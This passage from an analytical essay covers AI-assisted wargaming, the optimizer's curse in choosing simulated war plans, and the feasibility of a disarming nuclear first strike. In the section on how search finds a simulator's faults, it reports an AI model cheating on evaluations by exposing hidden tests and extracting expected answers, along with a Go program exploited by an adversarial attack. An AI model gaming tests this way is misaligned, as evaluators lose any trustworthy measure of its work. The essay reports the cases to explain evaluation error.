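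No one knew how Soviet leaders would behave, so the designers planned several versions of each side, called Ivan 1, Ivan 2, Sam 1, Sam 2 and so on. An analyst could run the same American plan against a cautious Ivan and a reckless one. Early trials followed a war from a Soviet invasion of southwest Asia, through fighting in Europe, to an intercontinental nuclear exchange. The designers used the method to find out which assumptions mattered, and they said it should not really be called wargaming.

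In one respect RSAS was better suited to this than a language model is. *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (Schwabe, 1985) describes agents made largely of rules that a person could read and a computer could run. If Ivan invaded Iran, an analyst could find the rule responsible and argue about it. *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (Levin and Builder, 1982) presents this openness to debate as a main reason for automating the players. Panda and Reddie complain that language models offer only an opaque version of such older programs. But writing the rules took experts a lot of work, and Ivan could do only what the rules allowed.

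Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, reported that having to write the rules could change how people thought about escalation. It also made the enemy's strategy an explicit variable, whereas most combat simulations hid it in scripts. RSAS cannot show whether computers escalate more than people, because how readily its Red agent, Ivan, used nuclear weapons depended on the rules written for it.

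The RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS) did reach the military. Howe, Shlapak and Jones (1991), in *Adapting the RAND Strategy Assessment System to Force Assessment Studies*, matched its output to models already in use on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top officers, and found it valuable for many of the staff's assessments. Agreement with older models made RSAS acceptable to its users, but could not show that any of the models was right about a war. RSAS later developed into the Joint Integrated Contingency Model, described in a RAND tutorial, *JICM 3.0* (Fox and Jones, 1998). Davis has kept to the system's original purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (2022), he and Paul Bracken propose that AI should help players understand how an adversary with mistaken beliefs might see a crisis.

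### Ranking plans without predicting the war

Supporters of simulation can accept most of this and reply that a commander often only has to choose between two plans, which doesn't require a forecast. A model that is wrong about both plans may still rank them correctly, just as a bathroom scale that reads five kilograms too heavy can show which of two suitcases is heavier.

Let v be a plan's real chance of success and e the amount by which the simulation overstates it, so that the simulated rate is v + e. If plan A is really better than plan B, the simulation will rank them correctly as long as

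vA − vB > eB − eA.

A simulation can rank two plans correctly however large its errors are, unless it overrates the worse plan relative to the better one by at least the real difference between them.

| Fault in the simulation | Plan A, real | Plan B, real | Plan A, simulated | Plan B, simulated | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy air defences too weak, which helps both plans equally | 55% | 40% | 85% | 70% | Correct |
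| Mobile launchers stay in their garages, which mainly helps plan B | 55% | 40% | 60% | 85% | Reversed |

Simulations rank plans most reliably when the plans are similar and would fail for the same reasons, as with two routes for the same bombers. When the plans differ in kind, such as an air strike and a naval blockade, a fault in the model is likely to help one more than the other, so the ranking is less reliable. Testing the plans against several versions of the enemy is a useful check. If plan A beats plan B against every version, the commander can prefer A without knowing which one she faces, provided that the real enemy is reasonably like one of them.

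The reply is much weaker when the choice is whether to attack at all. In the first row of the table, the simulation ranks the plans correctly but overstates both by 30 points. A leader with the values used earlier, who thinks there is a 30% chance that the other side will attack first, needs a success rate above 81% to justify a strike. She would order plan A because the simulation gives it an 85% chance of success, but its real chance is 55%, so she should wait. Adding "wait" to the list of options wouldn't fix this. If the simulated air defences are too weak, every strike plan looks better than it is, but waiting doesn't. The shared error didn't affect the choice between A and B, but it biases the choice between striking and waiting towards attack. To score waiting fairly, the software would also have to predict what the enemy's leaders would do if nobody attacked them, and specialists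 trust models least for that kind of prediction.

### Where the three views part

Critics and supporters disagree partly about the direction of the error. Critics expect simulated success rates to be too high because a staff or a program has picked the best of many plans, while supporters expect a determined search for weaknesses to lower them. Specialists think the error could go either way, and the historical cases are consistent with that, although none involved software choosing among thousands of plans. Statistical methods can estimate fairly exactly how large an upward error such a search produces.

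The views also differ on whether a warning label would be enough. If leaders can learn to treat a simulation as a source of questions, the specialists' remedy is easy to apply and the critics' fear is exaggerated. But a label will do little if people tend to accept a figure stated confidently, whatever the briefing says about it. Evidence about how people use advice from machines is more relevant to this question than any definition of a wargame.

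Keay, whose RUSI commentary makes the favourable case, treats the stalemates in his simulated wars between language models as a guide to how a real war might develop. Panda and Reddie would treat these stalemates as facts about the model. A critic can agree with Panda and Reddie and still worry, because a model's tendencies matter a great deal if a president is taking its advice.

A disarming strike is the hardest case for all three views. Supporters assume that a simulation can be good enough to expose a bad plan, while critics assume that it can be convincing enough to win support for one. Both arguments depend on how well anyone can model the search for hidden submarines and mobile missiles. Part of that problem is physics, where Compton and colleagues trust models. The rest is a guess about what the other side's crews will do once they think an attack is coming.

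## Why the best of many simulated plans looks better than it is

The plan at the top of a long list usually got there partly by luck. Every simulated success rate contains some error, and a plan whose rate is overestimated is more likely to rank first than an equally good plan whose rate is not. The top plan's estimate therefore tends to be too high, even if the errors across the whole list average zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In the paper's simplest example, an analyst compares three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1 and is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

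### A hundred equally good plans

Suppose that every plan for a first strike has a real chance of success of 60%, and that each simulated rate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. About two-thirds of the estimates then lie between 50 and 70%. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the highest estimate among N plans averages

0.60 + 0.10 × k,

where k is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 30 options k is about 2, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay that draws on Russell and Norvig's textbook on AI. The table gives the results for other numbers of plans. Its last column uses the leader from the earlier example, who thinks there is a 30% chance that the other side will attack first and so needs a success rate above 81% to justify a strike.

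| Plans compared | k | Average best estimate | Real chance of success | Chance that the best estimate is above 81% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75.4% | 60% | 16% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.1% | 60% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 98.5% | 60% | Nearly 100% |

The last row is only approximate because a bell curve has no upper limit. With 10,000 plans, the curve would put the best estimate above 100% about a quarter of the time.

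If the staff compares ten plans, the leader will typically hear an estimate of 75% and wait, but if it compares 100, she will typically hear 85% and strike. The true expected value in both cases is −46 for striking and −27 for waiting, so the larger search leads her into a bad mistake, even though nobody lied to her and the software has no general tendency to favour attack.

### Sampling error and model error

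An error of 10 points could come entirely from chance in the simulation. If a plan succeeds 60% of the time and the software runs it only 24 times, its measured success rate has a standard error of 10 points. After 10,000 runs the standard error is about half a point, and the highest measured rate among 100 equally good plans averages only 61%.

Extra computing power helps only if the staff uses it to rerun the same plans. If a staff has the 10,000 simulations per decision that the US Air Force wants, and its plans all succeed 60% of the time, the best plan's apparent success rate depends heavily on how the staff divides the runs among the plans.

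| Use of 10,000 runs | Standard error for each plan | Average best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 plans, 1,000 runs each | 1.5 points | 62% |
| 100 plans, 100 runs each | 4.9 points | 72% |
| 1,000 plans, 10 runs each | 15.5 points | 100% |

In the last row, about six plans succeed in all ten of their runs by luck. The staff can correct for this with little extra computing by discarding the runs that ranked a plan first and running that plan again with new random numbers. The new estimate is free of this kind of luck.

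Rerunning the simulation with new random numbers does not remove model error, such as the mistaken assumption that the enemy's mobile launchers stay in their garages. Model error also differs between plans. A simulator that underrates night-time air defences will overestimate the success of night attacks, and one with poor terrain data may do the same for low-level flights. Picking the highest score therefore favours plans that the model overrates, just as it favours plans with lucky runs. If the 10-point error in the first table were all model error, the best of 100 plans would still average 85%, and the briefing would still report a margin of less than one point.

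Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied this version of the problem in civilian planning. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the errors were random noise. Researchers often tried to deal with it by splitting their data, choosing a policy with one part and evaluating it with a model built from the other. Bastani and colleagues tested this method on an artificial version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work. They designed it so no assignment could do better than chance. The usual methods still reported stable employment gains of around 60%, similar to the 22 to 75% in published studies. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that they found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their policies with a model in this way.

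Despite this result, the published gains may have been real. After hearing the criticism, one of the refugee placement teams established gains with a method that did not rely on a predictive model. That method needs outcomes from real decisions, preferably made at random, and no government can randomly assign first strikes to measure their outcomes.

Bastani and colleagues also give a small mathematical example that explains why an accurate model can fail badly. In military terms, suppose that a strike's chance of success rises in proportion to the share of the air force committed to it, reaches 100% when the share is 99%, and then drops to zero at full commitment because no fighters are left to guard the tankers. A straight line fitted to these results has a typical error of only about 6 percentage points. But it predicts 99.5% success at full commitment instead of zero, and a program that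 looks for the highest point on the line will choose that plan. Refitting the line to fresh data gives the same line. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden drop is artificial, but argue that a problem with many variables has many more places where such an error can occur. A campaign with hundreds of aircraft, targets and timings is a problem of this kind.

### How search finds a simulator's faults

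Suppose a fault in the simulation adds 30 points to the score of one plan in 1,000. A staff that writes ten plans by hand has about a 1% chance of including one of these. A program that tests 10,000 plans will include about ten, and if the plans are otherwise equally good, those ten will rank highest. Many programs then make small changes to their best plans, as the Swedish prototype does with its platoons, and so produce more plans that depend on the fault.

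Robotics researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because training a robot in simulation is cheaper than letting it damage itself. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) explains that a learning algorithm will exploit flaws in the physics model whenever doing so raises its score, and that the resulting behaviour can damage the real robot. The paper calls the overestimate the simulation optimization bias. It is the best score achievable on a limited sample of simulated conditions, averaged over many such samples, minus the best average score that any single behaviour could achieve across all conditions. The paper proves that this difference is never negative.

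To counter this bias, Muratore and colleagues vary the simulator's masses, friction and other settings during training, and stop only when an estimate of the remaining bias is small enough. Behaviour trained this way worked without further training on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. War planners could similarly vary the reliability of missiles or the alertness of enemy crews, which would expose a plan that works only at one exact setting. Varying the settings wouldn't help if they were all wrong in the same direction, and planners can't test a plan against a real enemy as easily as the researchers could test trained behaviour on a real machine.

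A plan can also look better than it is because the simulation defines success badly. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a RAND study of AI mission planning for air combat by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, warns that the reward function, the rule that scores each outcome, can change an AI system's behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly. If a simulation counts a disarming strike as successful when it destroys 90% of the known launchers, a program can score highly without ever searching for unknown ones.

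Breaking Defense (2020) described a DARPA programme called Gamebreaker, which deliberately used AI to find asymmetries in strategy games and report them to people such as military planners. Northrop Grumman planned to build its entry in *Command: Modern Operations*, a detailed simulator of modern warfare. Finding an asymmetry is valuable if it exists in real war, but some asymmetries may come from programming mistakes in the game. The score looks the same in both cases, so someone who knows the weapons has to work out which it is.

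The board game Go shows that a similar weakness can exist even when the simulation is perfect. Its rules are completely known, and KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, had learned from millions of games against itself. In 2022 and 2023, a group including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained another program to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against versions of KataGo that played better than any human, although amateurs could beat it. It won by steering games toward a large ring of stones that KataGo misjudged, a situation that had rarely come up in self-play. Similarly, a high success rate for a war plan found through self-play means that the plan beats opponents like those in its training, but a real enemy may do something that none of them tried.

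Recent AI systems also exploit faults in the tests they are given. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one case the model submitted code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

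METR summarises such tests as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number reliable, and it disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication.

The comparison with war planning is limited because a conventional program that can only choose targets and routes cannot read a simulator's source code, though a language model with permission to write and run code might be able to. In both cases, however, people have to notice when a success depends on a flaw in the test. METR's evaluators knew what a legitimate solution looked like and searched for violations. A planning staff wants unexpected plans, so it may not recognise at once that a surprising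 success depends on a bug.

### How large the effect has been in practice

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, shows how luck can affect a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069 there. The site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best, so a company could raise its score by submitting more versions, even if none was better. Visitors to the site saw only the published score. A leader who sees only the winning plan is in the same position unless her staff also tells her how many plans they tried.

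Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect more directly. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored better on a small set of test questions. They also scored the results on 600 questions not used for selection. When the selection set had 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600. With 256 questions, the difference fell to 1 to 5 points.

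Hu and Tang found the same pattern in GEPA, an existing program for improving instructions. With 16 questions, GEPA reported an improvement of 38.8 points at sorting general questions by type, but the real improvement was 19.2. On bank customers' queries, it reported a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. When GEPA started from instructions that were already good, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. A search can therefore overstate its gains whether or not it finds something better, and the overstatement is largest relative to the real gain when little improvement is left to find.

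A filter can produce this bias even without ranking. Hu and Tang calculate that if a change really makes things worse by one standard deviation of the error, and people look at it only when it seems to help, they will overestimate its effect by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. In the strike example, suppose a staff tests a single 60% plan and briefs it only if it scores above 81%. The plan will rarely score that high, but when it does, the briefed figure will average about 85%.

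These figures all concern language models and should not be applied directly to a war, but they show that the effect can be large in working software.

### When the plans really differ

Assuming that all plans are equally good usually overstates the curse. If one plan is far better than the rest, it will win without luck. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper gives figures for three options whose real values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When they differ by three standard deviations, the average overestimate is 0.07 standard deviations and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 points, these overestimates are 5.4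 and 0.7 points. The original paper put the larger one at 2.2 points because of a mistake in its simulation.

The same reasoning leads to a correction. Let t be the standard deviation of the plans' real chances of success and s the standard deviation of the errors. The estimates vary for both reasons, and their variance is t² + s². Only t² of this reflects real quality, so on average the same fraction of a plan's lead over the average plan is real:

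corrected estimate = average + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (estimate − average).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the average. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction of this kind, in which the analyst combines each estimate with what she already believed about such options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a paper that its author and a colleague published the year after Smith and Winkler's. That paper used a similar method and has been cited only three times in about 20 years.

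Suppose that t is 5 points, s is 10 points and the average plan succeeds 60% of the time. The fraction is 0.0025 / 0.0125, or 0.2. The best of 100 estimates will average 88%, which is 28 points above the average plan. A fifth of that lead is 5.6 points, so the corrected estimate is about 66%. The search has found a plan somewhat better than average, but striking still has an expected value of about −41, compared with −27 for waiting.

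The reported figure alone does not tell a leader how much correction it needs.

| Real spread of plans (t) | Error (s) | Fraction of the lead that is real | Average best estimate of 100 | Corrected estimate | Above the 81% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 points | 0.2 | 88% | 66% | No |
| 10 points | 10 points | 0.5 | 95% | 78% | No |
| 10 points | 5 points | 0.8 | 88% | 82% | Yes |

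The first and last rows both show 88% but lead to opposite decisions. The two cases would also look alike inside the software, because the estimates have the same overall spread in both. A staff can calculate that spread from its list of plans, but to divide it between t and s, it needs to know how wrong the simulator is, and it can't learn that from the list.

This limits how much shrinkage can help. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), another blog post, notes that shrinkage leaves some bias if the analyst assumes the wrong spread of real values. Staff who trust their simulator might use the last row of the table when the first is correct, and so lower 88% to 82% instead of 66%. The best method also depends on what the decision-maker wants, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments. A correction that is right on average over many searches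 may not be the best one for the particular option that won, or for minimising the loss from choosing badly. A government considering one strike has more reason to care whether the correction is right for that plan than whether it is right on average over many wars.

Hu and Tang found that shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement in runs that used 16 questions, but errors in particular settings still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high, because all the candidates shared part of the error. Testing the starting and final instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The equivalent for a war plan would be new evidence about the enemy or the weapons, not more runs of the same simulator.

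### Shared errors and an opponent who also searches

Similar plans tend to share their errors. If 100 plans send the same bombers past the same radars, a mistake about the radars raises or lowers all their scores and gives none of them an advantage. Suppose the total error still has a standard deviation of 10 points, but the plans share half its variance. The part that differs between plans then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the highest score among 100 equally good plans averages 78%, too low to justify the strike. If they share 90% of the variance, the highest score averages 68%. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the competing instructions shared between 40 and 56% of the error variance, so an even split is plausible.

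Searching more plans doesn't increase a shared error, but the error is still there, and shrinkage can't remove it because the average plan has it too. If the shared error is 7 points in favour of attack, the best of the 100 plans is back at about 85%.

The exaggeration can be reversed if the simulated enemy searches for replies as hard as the attacker searches for plans. Suppose the software tests each of 100 plans against 100 enemy replies and scores each plan by its worst result. Suppose also that every plan has a true success rate of 60% against every reply, and that each of the 10,000 estimates has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best plan will then score only about 44%. In this simplified case, testing each plan against seven or eight replies would be enough to cancel the exaggeration from choosing among 100 plans. This supports the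 hope that AI wargaming could make leaders more cautious. However, the Korean and Swedish systems give the enemy far less freedom, and no simulated enemy can use an option that the simulator leaves out.

### What would settle its size

Robotics researchers measure a simulator's error by comparing simulated with real performance. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines the sim-to-real gap as a method's score in simulation minus its score on the real robot. It also recommends checking whether methods that rank highly in simulation rank highly in reality.

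To measure the optimizer's curse in war plans, an army could take 50 small battle problems and have its software search 100 plans for each. It would then test the winning plan and one randomly chosen plan from each search in live field exercises, against a unit free to respond as it liked. The gap between simulated and live results for the random plans would measure the simulator's general optimism or pessimism. Any additional gap for the winning plans would measure the optimizer's curse.

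If t were 5 points and s were 10, the winning plans would average 88% in simulation and 66% in the field. With 50 exercises, the standard error of the field result would be about 7 points, so a 22-point gap would be clear. Such a test is practical for platoons defending a road. The public descriptions of WarMatrix and SCEPTER include no comparable test.

A leader who has no such test can still check the average score of the plans on the list. If the errors are independent and the simulator has no general bias, the winner's real chance of success should on average lie between that average and the winner's own score. Selection can therefore have inflated a winning score of 88% by only about 3 points if the list averages 85%, but by as much as 28 points if it averages 60%. The list average would not reveal a fault that raises every plan's score. For an attack on hidden missiles and submarines,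 field exercises could reveal such a fault only if the defending crews hid as well as the real ones would.

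## Whether a disarming first strike could work as simulated

The estimate for a disarming strike can be badly wrong even if the staff tested only one plan, and so could not have chosen a plan that did well by luck. Most attacks can succeed while missing some of their targets, but a disarming strike fails if enough weapons survive to retaliate. A handful of nuclear weapons may be enough, so the attacker has to be right about nearly every target.

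### How planners calculate the result

The calculation starts with a list of targets, such as missile silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bomber bases. For each one, planners estimate f, the chance that the attacker knows where it is when the weapons arrive, and k, the chance that one weapon sent to the right place destroys it. If the attacker sends n weapons and they fail independently of one another, the chance of destroying the target is

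f × [1 − (1 − k)<sup>n</sup>].

If one weapon has an 80% chance (k) of destroying a target whose position is certain, two have a 96% chance and four have a 99.84% chance. But when the position is uncertain, the chance of destroying the target can't exceed f, the probability that the attacker has the position right, however many weapons the attacker sends.

Silos do not move, so f is close to 1 and k depends mostly on accuracy. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. If a warhead can destroy the silo from a distance R, the usual formula puts its chance of doing so at

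1 − 0.5<sup>(R/CEP)²</sup>.

A warhead destroys a silo if it lands within a distance R, and half of the warheads aimed at a silo land within a distance called the circular error probable (CEP). When R equals the CEP, one warhead has a 50% chance of destroying the silo. Halving the CEP raises the chance to 94%, while doubling the warhead's explosive power raises it only to 67%, because R grows with the cube root of the power. The usual estimate, given in Scientific American (1983), was that the silos of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles could withstand a blast pressure of up to 2,000 pounds per square inch, but that strength protects them less as guidance improves.

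Mobile launchers are hard to target because they can move after they are seen. A launcher that can drive at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 17 kilometres of where a satellite saw it 20 minutes ago. If a warhead destroys launchers up to 5 kilometres away, the attacker needs at least 12 warheads to cover that circle. If the sighting is only five minutes old, the radius is about 4 kilometres and one warhead is enough. The weapon's flight time, which may be half an hour for a long-range ballistic missile, adds to the age of the sighting unless the weapon can change course on the way.

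Suppose the enemy has 100 launchers and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is the individual chance raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

In the first row, five enemy launchers survive. If each carried ten warheads, the enemy would still have 50, though a briefing could make the result sound like a victory by describing it as "95% of enemy launchers destroyed". For a sense of scale, William Daugherty, Barbara Levi and Frank von Hippel estimated in the 1980s that 100 one-megaton warheads, aimed to kill as many Americans as possible, could promptly kill between 25 and 66 million.

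An attacker with a 95% chance of sinking each of ten submarines has a 60% chance of sinking them all, compared with a 0.6% chance of destroying 100 launchers on land at the same odds per target. But an American Ohio-class submarine can carry at least 20 missiles, each with several warheads, so missing one submarine could be worse than missing several launchers on land.

### Errors that affect every launcher

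These figures assume that the attacker's failures are independent. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of an intelligence error, such as an undiscovered tunnel complex, that leaves some launchers unlocated. A strike based on that error cannot destroy every launcher, so the overall chance of complete success in the last row falls from 90% to about 81%. A simulation that treats the target list as complete will still give 90%, however many times it is run.

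The leader in the earlier example needed a success rate just above 81% to justify a strike. At 90%, the case for attacking would be clear, but at 81.4%, the more exact figure, the choice is almost even. If the chance of the shared error were 15% rather than 10%, the success rate would be 77% and she should wait. Her decision can therefore depend on whether the chance of an unnoticed error is 10% or 15%, which her staff cannot measure.

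The enemy may also fire before the attack arrives. If the chance of this is 20%, the 81% falls to 65%. This is another shared failure, because a single order can launch every missile the attack was meant to destroy.

Shared causes can also make complete success more likely. Suppose an attacker destroys 95 of 100 launchers on average. If the failures are independent, he almost never destroys them all. But if he has broken the enemy's codes, he might find and destroy all 100 launchers 95% of the time, and none the other 5%, when the codes have changed. An average of five launchers survive in both cases, so a planner who knows only the average cannot tell which case applies.

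### The 2006 model of a strike on Russia

Analysts have made such calculations for decades. Leitenberg (2026) surveys more than 40 models of an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union in a largely historical study of American counterforce weapons (those aimed at an enemy's nuclear forces). In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) used a simple model of the same type to argue that mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, might be ending. They concluded that the United States could conceivably disarm the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China.

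Lieber and Press simulated an attack on Russia that sent 2,890 nuclear weapons against 799 targets, or about 3.6 for each. The surprise attack came in peacetime, with Russia's submarines in port, its bombers on a few runways and its mobile missiles in their garrisons. They also judged that Russia's early-warning system would probably not give its leaders enough time to retaliate. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a post on a website about Russian strategic forces, stressed that they meant destroying literally every launcher, and called the argument convincing "at first". To have an even chance of destroying all 799 targets, an attacker would need a 99.91% chance of destroying each one, assuming the outcomes are independent.

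James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School objected that the simulation's assumptions decided its outcome. His letter appears in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange between Lieber and Press and three critics. Wirtz argued that a government would have little reason to attack outside a crisis, and that in a crisis both sides would probably put their forces on alert. Sending a few submarines to sea and a few missiles out of garrison would remove the opportunity for a disarming strike. He also thought that even a remote possibility of retaliation would deter almost any leader.

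Lieber and Press replied that they had varied the reliability and accuracy of the American weapons and reported the results, so they had not assumed that everything would work perfectly. They also doubted that Russia could protect itself for long by putting its forces on alert. Its submarines rarely patrolled, so their crews were losing the skills to avoid detection, and the United States was getting better at tracking submarines and mobile launchers. China's force was then so small that putting it on alert would hardly have helped.

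Testing weapon reliability does not answer Wirtz's point about readiness. The two sides disagreed less about a strike in a crisis than they seemed to, because Lieber and Press's original article said that a pre-emptive strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably still fail. A leader who fears an attack is likely to face an alerted enemy, so a success rate calculated for a surprise strike in peacetime would be the wrong figure to show her.

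The target list has also changed since 2006. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press expected China's arsenal to grow from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. A model that still used China's small 2006 force would produce a confident answer based on an outdated arsenal.

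The exchange of letters also covered how many surviving weapons it would take to deter a leader from attacking. Tom Sauer, another critic, thought one accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough. Lieber and Press answered that governments had risked far more than one city in both world wars. In the 1950s, American leaders planned a massive nuclear attack if a Soviet invasion of Europe seemed imminent, although they were never certain of escaping retaliation. This history weakens Wirtz's claim that a remote risk of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. But it doesn't show that leaders would accept five or ten surviving missiles. Lieber and Press themselves say that American plans changed once officials expected that the Soviets could destroy several cities in reply.

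### The case that hiding is getting harder

Countries protect nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, as with silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better accuracy has undermined hardening and better remote sensing has undermined hiding. The argument about accuracy is strong and rests on fairly simple physics. The argument about hiding depends on how well the attacker can combine satellite, drone and radar sightings of moving targets, and AI might help most with that task.

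Several writers expect AI to help a great deal with a disarming strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence may make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and that preventive strikes would then carry a much lower risk of retaliation. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could upset the balance that has limited great-power war since the late 1950s. Software could plausibly make missiles easier to find by learning how a missile brigade usually disperses, then searching 30 kilometres of likely road instead of 900 square kilometres of countryside, for every brigade at once.

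The estimate for submarines is harder to defend. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. An attacker would have to know where every submarine on patrol was at the same moment and keep track of them all until the weapons arrived.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that there is not yet enough evidence to assess empirically how AI affects nuclear stability. He expects a new technology to pass through a "hype period", when people overestimate its effectiveness, and sometimes a later period when they trust it too little. People are most likely to believe falsely that AI can find every launcher during the hype period, when the fewest results exist to contradict them.

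### The case that AI also helps the defender

Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND paper on AI and nuclear war, makes the main opposing argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a favourable review of the book, explains why Geist thinks no amount of computing can be relied on to lift the fog of war.

One problem is that sensor data may be wrong, sometimes because of enemy deception. To decide which reports to ignore, the attacker needs a theory of which sources are unreliable, and cannot get one from more data of the same doubtful quality. If a brigade has parked inflatable launchers beside a road, a hundred more photographs of the road may only make the attacker more confident that the launchers are real.

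Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Many different arrangements of enemy forces can fit the same set of sightings. Extra sightings rule some of them out, but in the worst case the work of finding which arrangements fit all the sightings grows faster than the attacker can add computers, and mobile launchers may move before the calculation finishes.

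Lin points out that this applies only to the worst case, and that many real battlefields may be easier. Programs can also settle for an approximate answer, which often takes far less computing. This reply is good for most military uses but weaker for a disarming strike, because a strike based on a picture of the battlefield that is correct for 95 of every 100 launchers would leave the other five unharmed.

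Defenders will also respond with deception. Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* describes what Geist, its author, calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. Suppose a country hides its 100 launchers among 400 decoys. If the attacker's software labels 95% of objects correctly, he will miss five launchers and strike 20 decoys. He can have the software treat every doubtful object as real, but he then needs many more weapons. Sending three at each of the 500 objects would take 1,500.

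According to Lin, the defender has an advantage because he knows his own forces best. He can test decoys and jammers against his own simulation of the attack, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what they are. Lieber and Press (2016) concede part of this in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, since they think many countries could make their forces much more likely to survive, given enough time and motivation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. An attacker might have an advantage for a year or two before the defender adapts, but he could not easily tell when it had ended, and his simulation would still be using old sightings of the defender's forces.

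A country that fears a first strike may also turn to automation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses systems that would ensure retaliation if a first strike destroyed a country's command network. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would check for a response from the General Staff after detecting an attack and pass launch authority to local commanders if none came. Trying to disarm a country with such a system by killing its leaders could trigger the retaliation the strike was meant to prevent.

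Geist's case against perfect awareness seems stronger than the case for it, at least when the target is a large country with submarines at sea and mobile missiles on alert. His case is weaker for a small arsenal with few hiding places. If a country had eight launchers and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all eight 92% of the time, assuming no single error affected several of the attacks. High confidence in a disarming strike is not always absurd, but it is best supported when there are few targets, little warning and a defender who has not adapted.

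### Conventional attacks on a weaker state

A conventional attacker who can strike again has much better odds. If he destroys 80% of 100 launchers on the first day and 80% of the remainder on each day after that, 20 survive the first day, four the second and on average fewer than one the third. This works only if he can tolerate the damage the surviving launchers do in the meantime. A single missile may wreck a hangar if its warhead is conventional, or destroy a city if it is nuclear.

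Conventional weapons are less suited than nuclear weapons to disarming a nuclear power in a single strike. Lieber and Press note that even the most powerful American conventional bomb has the force of three to five tons of TNT, against roughly 300 tons for the weakest nuclear weapon in the arsenal. Because blast radius grows with the cube root of explosive force, the nuclear weapon can destroy a target from about four times as far away. This gives it a margin for error when the target has moved or when jamming or bad weather has thrown off the aim.

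Forecasts of a quick victory in the Gulf War were right, and the ground offensive ended in a ceasefire after 100 hours. But Iraq fired nearly 90 Scud missiles, and the US Air Force's own survey later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile Scud launcher. The coalition could win without destroying the launchers because the missiles carried conventional warheads.

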